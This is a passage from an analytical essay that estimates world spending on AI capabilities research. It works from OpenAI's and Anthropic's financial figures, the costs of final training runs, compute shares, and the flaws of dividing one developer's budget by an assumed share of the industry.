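| Total operating costs | 12.65 | 16.98 | 17.52 |
| Operating loss | 8.06 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

*We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) gives the 2025 costs, citing Reuters' report on a draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the half-year figures. The third-quarter computing cost comes from Sacra, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same total for operating costs after rounding.

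Anthropic's operating costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion, which is 2.7 times its operating costs for all of 2025 and slightly more than OpenAI's for that year.

Unlike OpenAI's research line, these totals can't be used as a lower bound, because the compute and infrastructure line doesn't separate research from serving customers. Sacra warns that comparing that line with revenue doesn't establish a gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of delivering what was sold.

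The prospectus may contain a better split elsewhere, since American rules require a research total and companies often give it in a note to the accounts. Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, also suggests that the filing includes some measure of profit on sales. The cost of serving customers could be worked out from such a margin only if the margin deducted all of that cost, including the computing for people who use Claude for free.

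A crude lower bound is still possible for 2025. Suppose Anthropic made no profit on serving customers, so that the computing needed to serve them cost the full $4.59 billion they paid. That would leave about $2.7 billion of the compute line for research and other internal work. The true research figure is probably much higher, because it also includes researchers' pay and because assuming no profit is pessimistic for a company that sells access to its models. The method gives no useful lower bound for 2026, when revenue was well above the cost of computing.

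Other costs in the filing are further from research. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss partly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, which Nolan describes as an employee programme. These charges were non-cash and did nothing to improve Claude, but they made up 11% of the quarter's operating costs.

Anthropic also blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. This was about half of the quarter's spending on compute and infrastructure. The part spent on research belongs in a capabilities total, but the high price means that Anthropic's spending on computing grew faster than the amount of computing it used.

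### Why an $80.7 billion loss is not spending

Anthropic's operating costs for the first half of 2026 were $17.0 billion. Its revenue was $16.3 billion and its net loss was $80.7 billion, but adding those two figures would overstate its spending at almost $100 billion.

Most of the difference is a $72.4 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar agreements with investors. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, the shares it has promised are worth more, and it records the increase as an expense.

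Suppose Larkspur borrows $50 million through a note that the lender can exchange for a tenth of the company. Investors value Larkspur at $500 million, so the promised shares are worth $50 million. A year later they value it at $2 billion, and the same shares are worth $200 million. If the accounts value the note at what those shares are worth, Larkspur records the $150 million increase as an expense, even though it has not spent that money on chips or anything else.

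Mowshowitz explains Anthropic's loss in the same way and adds that investors had already effectively converted the notes into shares. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

The revaluation charge and the $0.7 billion operating loss make up $73.1 billion of the net loss. The remaining $7.7 billion is also outside operating costs, so it was not spent on computing or researchers.

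OpenAI's accounts for 2025 contain a similar charge, of $41.6 billion. It helped turn an operating loss of $20.9 billion into a net loss of $60.4 billion. OpenAI attributed $21.8 billion of the net loss to other investors with interests in the business, leaving the widely quoted loss of $38.5 billion, which is more than the company's total spending of $34 billion that year.

The same measure was far too low in 2024, when the loss attributable to OpenAI was $5.1 billion and its research expense alone was $7.8 billion. Net losses can therefore be well above or well below spending, which makes them a poor way to estimate it.

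Operating losses leave out the revaluations, but they understate spending because they subtract revenue. Anthropic's operating loss fell from $8.1 billion in 2025 to $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while its operating costs nearly tripled.

The amount of investors' money a company has used up has the same flaw. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic "has spent very little money" because it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is a reasonable measure of how much outside money the company has needed, but it excludes the tens of billions that customers paid and Anthropic then spent.

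Money a company raises counts as spending only when the company uses it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, offers 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. Selling them all would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. That money could pay for a great deal of research in later years, but it doesn't belong in a total for 2025.

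### The lower bound for 2025

The best lower bound for 2025 is OpenAI's research and development expense, about $19 billion. The figure comes from leaked audited accounts and excludes marketing and the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's accounts support only a crude lower bound of $2.7 billion, and DeepMind's latest figure is $1.4 billion for 2024. These lower figures don't cast doubt on OpenAI's, because a lower bound on one company's spending doesn't limit what another spends.

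Excluding safety research and product engineering would lower the $19 billion. Removing a tenth for safety and a fifth for product work, both guesses, would leave $13.4 billion. Counting only Microsoft's research charges would give $10.6 billion. I would use $19 billion as the floor, since totals based on research expense normally include some safety and product work, but I think almost nobody could reasonably dispute a floor of $10 billion.

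The lower bound applies to both the narrow and the middle definitions of capabilities spending. It does not carry over directly to the broad definition, which counts the purchase price of equipment instead of the rent developers pay, and so would exclude much of what Microsoft charges OpenAI.

The floor for 2025 is 15 times Hilton's floor of about $1.3 billion for 2020, or growth of about 72% a year. American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over that period, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Even the $10.6 billion figure is about eight times Hilton's floor.

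World spending may not have grown fifteenfold, because the two lower bounds come from different companies. Part of the increase reflects better evidence about a company that spends more, and DeepMind's accounts for 2020 may have left out computing that Google paid for. OpenAI's research expense grew 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI is a single fast-growing developer, so world spending may have grown at a different rate.

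The new lower bound is also higher than Hilton's central guess for global spending, about $13 billion, and slightly higher than the geometric midpoint of Hilton's range, $18.4 billion.

The floor for 2026 will probably be much higher again, at more than $30 billion. If research still made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter, it came to nearly $12 billion in those three months. OpenAI has not published the research figure needed to confirm this estimate.

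## Separating research from the cost of serving customers

Few developers besides OpenAI publish a separate figure for research spending. Public figures usually cover a developer's total budget or the cost of training its latest model, and neither is a good substitute. The total budget is too high because it also includes answering users, advertising and running offices, which made up 44% of OpenAI's spending in 2025.

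The price of training a model is far too low as an estimate of research spending, because it normally covers only the final training run. Before that run starts, the developer has paid for experiments on smaller models, for generating training data and for training models that it never releases. The final runs behind the models OpenAI released around 2024 cost roughly $500 million, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money and computing behind AI. OpenAI's research and development expense in 2024 was $7.8 billion, about 16 times as much.

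The cost of final training runs can fall while total spending on research compute rises, so it can be a misleading guide to research spending. GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had found better methods of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, which let a smaller model outperform a bigger one on many tasks. Meanwhile, press projections showed OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, data generation and training, rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

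### OpenAI's computing bill for 2024

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 computing costs from reports in The Information and The New York Times. Journalists had seen documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were forecasts.

| Use | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3.0 | Press reports |
| Other research computing | 2.0 | A reported charge of $1 billion, doubled |
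| Inference (answering users) | 1.8 | Press reports |
| Total | 6.8 | |

Epoch AI doubled the reported $1 billion for research computing because that figure was "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI was spreading the cost over that time. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, so a $1 billion charge for 2024 implies $2 billion of spending. It is unclear from the reports how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI adds the two together as $5 billion of research compute.

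The two-year period is a guess. Over four years, the same charge would imply $4 billion of spending and bring research compute to $7 billion, which the audited accounts make unlikely. American companies generally expense rented research computing in the year they use it, so the $7.8 billion research line should contain all of it. That would leave only $0.8 billion for everything else in the line. OpenAI's salaries alone came to about $700 million in 2024, excluding shares given to staff, according to press figures in Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). Research compute of $5 billion fits the accounts much better, although $4 billion remains possible.

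The inference figure also looks reasonable. It implies that OpenAI kept about half of its $3.7 billion in revenue after paying for the computing that served users. It presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

To estimate spending on final training runs, Epoch AI used the models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. This window is a quarter later than the spending period because developers pay for training some months before release.

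GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of final runs. Epoch AI had better evidence about the size of the cluster that trained it than about the number of operations, so it multiplied three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints give a cost of about $390 million. The three low ends give $130 million and the three high ends $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at an extreme at once. The estimate that final runs made up about 10% of research compute is therefore good enough to show that their share was small, but not to distinguish 8% from 15%.

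### From operations to dollars

For most other models, researchers estimate how many arithmetic operations the training took and convert that number into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The peak is the number of operations a chip could do in a second if it never waited for anything. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves in practice. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the part in brackets is the useful work one chip does in an hour.

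For example, training a model might take 3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, each chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations an hour, so the training takes about 3.37 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips could finish in ten weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $6.7 million.

The estimated cost depends heavily on utilisation and the hourly price, which developers rarely disclose. The same model costs $3.6 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, but $16.9 million at 15% utilisation and $3 an hour.

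Reinforcement learning makes the estimate even harder. In this kind of post-training, the model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than ordinary training. An operation costs five times as much at 5% utilisation as at 25%.

### Two Chinese developers with published accounts

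OpenAI in 2024 could have been unusual. In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute, which made it possible to test this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those figures with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

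| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Period of model releases | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Final runs as a share of research compute | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

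Final runs were a minority of research compute at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. The exact percentages are much less certain.

Denain and Wu handled the uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for utilisation, price and any unknown operation counts 50,000 times. In each draw they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on market conditions. This is sensible because if chips were cheaper than expected for one model, they were probably cheaper for the rest too. It also makes the ranges wider, since errors don't cancel out across models. However, the article gives inconsistent utilisation figures for reinforcement learning, with 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that part of training considerably more expensive.

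MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. But that comparison is a little unfair, because it removes Hailuo's final runs and keeps the research that led to them in the total.

MiniMax's spending figure is also doubtful. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI, in a separate breakdown from the same prospectus, gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both figures can be right only if Denain and Wu define research compute differently from Epoch AI. If the nine-month figure is correct, MiniMax spent more than $141 million over the full year, and its final runs took less than 22.6% of it. Z.ai's share may also be too high, because its $216 million covers only fees to outside computing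 suppliers, not research on its own equipment.

Assuming a one-quarter lag could instead make the shares too low. If the real delay between spending and release is two quarters, the comparison should use an earlier period. These fast-growing companies were spending less then, so the shares would be higher.

All these figures are shares of spending. Final training runs account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because developers plan them carefully to keep the chips busy, whereas experiments crash, wait in queues and need debugging. For example, if final runs took 10% of the spending and achieved 30% utilisation, while everything else achieved 15%, they would account for about 18% of the operations.

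Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively less on experiments. They should be able to, since they can read published research, train on a stronger model's answers, or learn from a rival's success that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. Z.ai's share doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If followers can skip most of the experiments, multiplying the cost of their final runs by ten, as OpenAI's ratio suggests, would greatly overstate their research spending and inflate the world total.

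### Anthropic's computing, estimated and reported

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to test estimates based on press reports. Before it came out, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 budget from four figures in The Information. Anthropic expected a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of $9.7 billion. It had spent $4.1 billion on training models, which Epoch AI treated as its total spending on research compute. It also expected a gross margin of 40%, so serving customers would have cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

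| $ billion, 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Everything else | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Total | 9.7 | 12.6 |

The computing estimate was only $0.5 billion, or 7%, too low. The gap could come from the prospectus's wider category, "compute and infrastructure", or from the use of forecasts. Dividing the full $7.3 billion in Epoch AI's proportions gives about $4.4 billion for research compute. Even if the whole gap was spent on serving customers, research compute is still $4.1 billion, well above the crude minimum of $2.7 billion, which assumes Anthropic made no profit on its service.

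The estimate for everything else was far too low, most likely because the projected loss was EBITDA, a measure of earnings that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Companies often exclude share-based pay as well. According to Sacra, Anthropic excludes it from the adjusted operating margin it now publishes, so Anthropic may have excluded it from its 2025 projection too. Press reports of a young company's losses are therefore unreliable for estimating its total costs, even when they work well for estimating its spending on computing.

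The prospectus also divides computing costs between research and service. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute in those six months, about as much as in all of 2025. This figure is a much better lower bound for Anthropic in 2026 than revenue could provide.

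"Less than a third" of the computing bill means serving customers cost under $3.0 billion, or less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue. If the 85% margin in Palazzolo's headline covers the same six months and the same costs, it puts the cost at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the computing bill, which is compatible with that limit.

### The gap in OpenAI's 2025 accounts

OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to press figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research and inference each took roughly half. Research compute would then be about $8 billion, compared with an audited research and development expense of $19.2 billion.

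Most of the $11 billion gap is unsurprising, because research expense includes staff pay. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that stock payments to employees were among the company's largest expenses in the first half of 2025. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI awarded about $6 billion of shares over the full year. They assume that 60% of staff effort goes into research, which implies that researchers received about $3.6 billion of those shares.

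Spending on their salaries was much smaller. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in mid-2025, with an average base salary of about $310,000 plus 40% for benefits. Sixty per cent of the total cost is about $0.8 billion for the year.

Pay therefore explains about $4.4 billion of the gap, though accountants usually spread the cost of a share award over several years, so the expense for 2025 may differ from the value of the awards. Microsoft's charges explain another $2.6 billion or so. Zitron's documents show that Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $10.6 billion for research and development, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all suppliers. The remaining $4 billion or so probably includes computing from other suppliers, data, contractors and software, but the published figures don't itemise it.

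The Microsoft charge is the most puzzling part. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion for all purposes, more than OpenAI's supposed cloud bill. Some of the difference is probably not for computing, because OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, roughly $2.6 billion, and such payments normally belong in cost of revenue. Without them, Microsoft's bill falls to $14.6 billion, but research then makes up 73% of it instead of half.

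Free users may explain the mismatch. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computing for paying users in 2025 and more than $8 billion on inference in total, so serving free users cost around $4 billion. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI books this as sales and marketing, since giving the product away is its main form of advertising. The audited sales and marketing expense of $5.7 billion is large enough to include it. But only $0.5 billion of that expense went to Microsoft, so other suppliers would have had to provide the remaining $3.5 billion of computing.

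OpenAI may instead have counted some computing for free users as research. That would be odd accounting, and nothing in the leaked figures shows it. If the research line included all $3.5 billion, OpenAI's true research expense would be about $15.7 billion instead of $19.2 billion. That is close to the $15 billion that Sevilla and colleagues had estimated for the company's total research and development, though their estimate came from different evidence and may have been too low.

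Free users can distort other estimates too. Subtracting only the cost of serving paying customers from a developer's computing bill overstates its research compute, because the remainder includes the cost of serving free users. For OpenAI in 2025, this method gives $11.8 billion, about $4 billion too much on Epoch AI's figures.

### Inference that serves research

A developer's own researchers also run trained models, so inference for research can be counted in the wrong category. The clearest case is reinforcement learning, in which a model must generate millions of attempts to learn from. Financial accounts and estimates normally treat this inference as training.

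Synthetic data, which models generate for training other models, is harder to classify. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, spends $20 million training a large model that it never releases. It spends another $5 million using that model to generate worked solutions to mathematics problems, then $3 million on the final training run of a small chatbot that learns from them. Larkspur could not have built the chatbot without the first $25 million, so all $28 million is research compute, including the $5 million of inference.

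AI agents that write code and run experiments create the same problem on a larger scale. Mowshowitz describes automating AI research as Anthropic's core business plan, so this use of computing should grow. A developer can account for it if staff record what each job was for, but outside estimates are more likely to miss it. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's inference cost from its margin on sales, which covers only the computing behind those sales. A press figure for "training" may also leave out the agents, and then neither number would include their computing. This could explain some of the $0.5 billion by which the prospectus exceeded the 2025 estimate.

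### Whether the research share is falling

The available figures only partly support the idea that research takes a smaller share of computing as revenue grows. The reasoning is that serving costs rise with the number of users, while a developer can choose how much to spend on research.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Research compute | Inference for users | Research share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
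| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | over $4.5 billion | under $3.0 billion | over half |

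Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell, as expected, although the amount spent on research compute still grew by more than half. The Microsoft charges suggest that the share may have fallen less than Epoch AI estimates.

Anthropic does not follow this pattern. Its revenue for six months of 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, yet the share of its computing used to serve customers fell from about 40% to less than a third. The cost of serving them fell from about 60 cents per dollar of revenue to less than 19. Part of that drop could come from different definitions, since one figure is from the press and the other from a prospectus, but definitions alone probably don't explain a drop this large. Revenue can grow without much extra computing if customers pay more per unit of computing or if the models become cheaper to run.

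That can also reverse. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Sacra reports that the figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing. Anthropic also estimated that price cuts had lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Price cuts raise the cost of serving customers relative to sales, but they don't show whether research's share of computing spending rose or fell.

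If a large developer discloses only its computing bill, it is reasonable to assume that between half and three-quarters of the bill is for research. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's research computing would then come to between $25 billion and $37.5 billion, a difference of $12.5 billion, before adding any researchers' pay.

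## Dividing one developer's budget by an assumed share

Even an exact research budget covers only one company. Hilton reached a world total by dividing DeepMind's budget by its assumed share of the industry:

total = budget ÷ share

The best budget to use now is OpenAI's 2025 research and development expense, which was $19.18 billion in the leaked accounts that Zitron reported.

| OpenAI's assumed share | World total, 2025 | Spending by everyone else |
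|---|---|---|
| 5% | $384 billion | $364 billion |
| 10% | $192 billion | $173 billion |
| 15% | $128 billion | $109 billion |
| 25% | $77 billion | $58 billion |
| 40% | $48 billion | $29 billion |

### How errors pass through the formula

Halving the assumed share doubles the estimated total. If we know only that OpenAI's share is between 5% and 40%, the estimate has an eightfold range, even if we know OpenAI's budget exactly.

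Uncertainty about the budget matters much less. The strictest reading of OpenAI's accounts counts only Microsoft's research charges, $10.59 billion, so the budget is uncertain by a factor of about 1.8. If the two errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

√((ln 8)² + (ln 1.8)²) ≈ 2.16, a factor of about 8.7

Settling every question about OpenAI's accounts would therefore shrink the range only from 8.7-fold to eightfold.

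Averaging the shares can also mislead. Suppose 5% and 40% are equally likely. Their average, 22.5%, gives a total of $85 billion, but the average of the two totals is $216 billion because the 5% share produces a much larger total. Using the geometric mean avoids this discrepancy. The geometric mean of the shares is about 14%, which gives $136 billion, the same as the geometric mean of the two totals.

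### The grounds for 10%

Hilton chose 10% because there were many American AI companies and a large Chinese effort, but these reasons show only that DeepMind's share was well below 100%. If 21 developers spend equal amounts, each has a share of 4.8%, but if one spends $200 million and the other twenty spend $10 million each, the largest has a share of 50%.

The estimated size of China's AI effort depends on the measure. China produced 30 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 32%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But Chinese firms attracted only 5% of that year's venture capital investment in AI, compared with about 75% for American firms, according to the OECD. Part of the gap exists because large companies such as Alibaba can fund research from their own sales.

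Hilton's 10% was also a guess about DeepMind in 2020, so it isn't evidence about OpenAI in 2025. The right share depends on the definition of capabilities spending. For example, if OpenAI did 25% of the research under the narrow definition and 10% under the middle one, the totals would be $77 billion and $192 billion, each correct for its definition.

### Staff, models and funding

Counting staff would understate OpenAI's share of global spending. If research took 60% of the effort of its 3,000 or so employees, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1,800 researchers, or under 2% of a hypothetical world total of 100,000. But its research expense came to more than $10 million for each of them, far more than a university could spend. A developer's share of researchers is close to its share of spending only if every researcher costs about the same, including the computing they use.

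Counting notable models gives OpenAI a 20% share, since it released 19 of the 95. Google released 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Epoch AI selects these models for technical advances, historical importance or citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list isn't a census. Counting models also gives a cheap model the same weight as an expensive one. For example, Meta and Z.ai each had three models on the list. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, while Meta's AI laboratory had the use of about a million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) at the end of 2025. Renting that capacity would cost about $12 billion a year at the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta, although some of it is used to serve users.

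Funding is the least stable measure. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, according to eWEEK's *AI Startups Raise Record $150B in 2025, Redefining Venture Capital*. Total AI funding, the figure to compare this with, depends on which companies count as AI companies. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) puts venture capital for AI firms at $258.7 billion. Figures from the data company Crunchbase in TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) imply a total of about $211 billion, of which 40% went to companies that build general-purpose models.

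| Measure for 2025 | OpenAI's share | Implied world total |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 20% | $96 billion |
| Funding of all AI firms (OECD) | 15% | $124 billion |
| Funding of all AI firms (Crunchbase) | 19% | $101 billion |
| Funding of general-purpose model companies (Crunchbase) | 47% | $41 billion |
| Funding of generative AI firms (OECD) | over 100% | none |

The last row is impossible because OpenAI's round alone exceeds the $35.3 billion of venture capital that the OECD counts for generative AI firms. The OECD must classify OpenAI differently or record only part of the round.

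All the funding shares leave out Google and Meta, which pay for AI mainly with advertising revenue. The shares also measure money raised, which a company may spend over several years.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Computing power is a better measure because it is a large part of research costs and covers big companies as well as start-ups. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

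That estimate starts from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which OpenAI disclosed was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, so that capacity could run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, which gives 1.74 million. This figure is fairly solid, because a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million.

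The world total is less certain because some chips were still waiting for installation. Epoch AI puts working capacity at 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's share is then 11% or 15%, respectively.

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September. The last column below assumes a world total of 16 million.

| Developer, end of 2025 | Median, million H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world |
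|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Together | 6.1 | | 38% |

The figures for Google and Meta are much less reliable than OpenAI's. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Multiplying 5 million by 69% and 46% gives 1.58 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo that OpenAI, its main rival, wrote for investors.

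If the world total were 12 million, the five medians would add up to 51%. But slower installation would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running, which brings the figure back to roughly 47%. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five used less than half of the world's AI compute would still hold, but only narrowly.

The five are the largest American developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that its researchers selected the companies they know best, so there are no matching figures for Chinese companies. OpenAI's figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Including those chips could raise the figure by up to about a quarter.

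### From a share of chips to a share of research

OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute differs from its share of research spending, because much of the remaining compute runs recommender systems, cloud services and other companies' models. Outside analysts think that about half of Meta's AI chips are used to choose posts and adverts. OpenAI also used about half of its own compute in 2025 to answer users rather than for research.

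Developers also pay different prices for compute. Google designs many of its own chips and pays no cloud company a profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks Google's compute may cost less than half as much as rented Nvidia chips. The same amount of research compute would then add much less to Google's spending than to OpenAI's.

A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. If OpenAI has 12.5% of the world's AI compute, there are seven H100-equivalents elsewhere for each one it uses. OpenAI's research expense was about $11,000 per H100-equivalent. Let *r* be research spending per H100-equivalent in the rest of the world, as a fraction of OpenAI's. Then:

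total = $19.18 billion × (1 + 7*r*)

| *r* | World total | OpenAI's share of research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $153 billion | 12.5% |
| 1/2 | $86 billion | 22% |
| 1/4 | $53 billion | 36% |

Dividing by the compute share assumes that *r* is 1, which is almost certainly too high for research at frontier developers. The value of *r* would be higher for all AI research, because that includes research on recommender systems. Nobody can currently calculate *r*. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the chips outside the large companies it tracks, let alone how the owners use them.

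### The share depends on the total

The most basic objection is that the method is circular. A developer's share is its budget divided by the total, so calculating the share requires already knowing the total. If someone picks a share of 10% because the resulting total of $192 billion sounds about right, the division gives them no new information about the total.

This method isn't circular if the share comes from evidence other than world research spending. Epoch AI, for example, estimated OpenAI's share of computing from electricity and chip sales. The result still depends on the assumption that research spending is proportional to computing, which may be wrong.

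Partial knowledge of rivals' spending also puts an upper limit on OpenAI's share. Alphabet spent $16.76 billion in 2025 on a category of costs that Epoch AI believes was mostly DeepMind's research. Just half of that, plus OpenAI's budget and the $4.1 billion Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic's research compute, comes to about $32 billion, so OpenAI's share can't be much above 60%. Rivals' budgets can't provide a minimum share, because there may always be more spending that nobody has found.

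### The developer with accounts may be unusual

The method uses whichever developer's accounts are available, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI is typical. OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other laboratory in 2025, so dividing its budget by an average developer's share would make the world total far too high.

The developer doesn't need to be typical, as long as the assumed share is its own. Repeating the calculation for a second company is a useful test, although even the relative size of two companies is hard to determine. Anthropic was 74% as large as OpenAI by electrical capacity, 68% by H100-equivalents, 42% by cloud spending and 37% by number of notable models.

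Dividing each company's 2025 spending on research compute, about $8 billion for OpenAI and $4.1 billion for Anthropic, by its share of a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents gives global estimates of $73 billion and $55 billion. Both are too high if other owners use less of their computing for research. Using OpenAI instead of Anthropic raises the estimate by about a third, even though the method and year are the same. The percentage difference would not change if the world total were 12 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's lower result could mean that its chips were cheaper, or that many arrived late in the year.

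### Shares change during the year

The result depends on when the compute share is measured, because a developer's budget covers a whole year and its share can change during that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025 while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI had 12.5% of the world's computing power in December, it had about 9.4% in January and 10.8% in the middle of the year. Dividing OpenAI's 2025 budget by the December share gives a global total of $153 billion, while using the mid-year share gives $177 billion.

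Using an average share for the year largely fixes this, and the correction of about 15% is small compared with the eightfold range. The correction would be larger for Anthropic, whose compute and infrastructure expense more than doubled during 2025. It was $2.3 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes, and the full-year figure that Dina reported implies $5.0 billion in the second. A single contract can also change shares abruptly. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX in May 2026 included a whole data centre with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had used at the end of 2025. The deal moved computing from one developer to another without adding to the world total.

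Reusing an old share in a later year is riskier. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that start with 20% of the world's compute between them and whose compute grows a third faster than the world's each year. Their share would double in about two and a half years, and dividing by the old share would then overestimate the world total by a factor of two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection of the supply and use of AI chips, also expected computing to become concentrated in the leading companies.

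### When the method is worth using

Dividing by a share is reasonable when only one budget is available and an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough. Hilton was in that position in 2022. The result should be a range of totals for a range of shares, with the evidence for those shares stated.

We can also use this method to test other estimates of the total by calculating the share they imply for OpenAI. If someone estimated world research spending in 2025 at $25 billion, OpenAI's share would be 77%, which is impossible given what Alphabet and Anthropic spend. An estimate of $1 trillion would put OpenAI's share at 1.9%. OpenAI has 12.5% of the world's AI compute, so research spending per H100-equivalent would have to be about seven times as high elsewhere as at OpenAI, which is very hard to believe.

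The formula is most accurate when the share is large. Suppose the spending of known developers added up to $80 billion, and this was probably between 70% and 90% of the world's total. The total would then be between $89 billion and $114 billion, so the high estimate would be less than a third above the low one, instead of eight times as large.

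## Adding up the developers one by one

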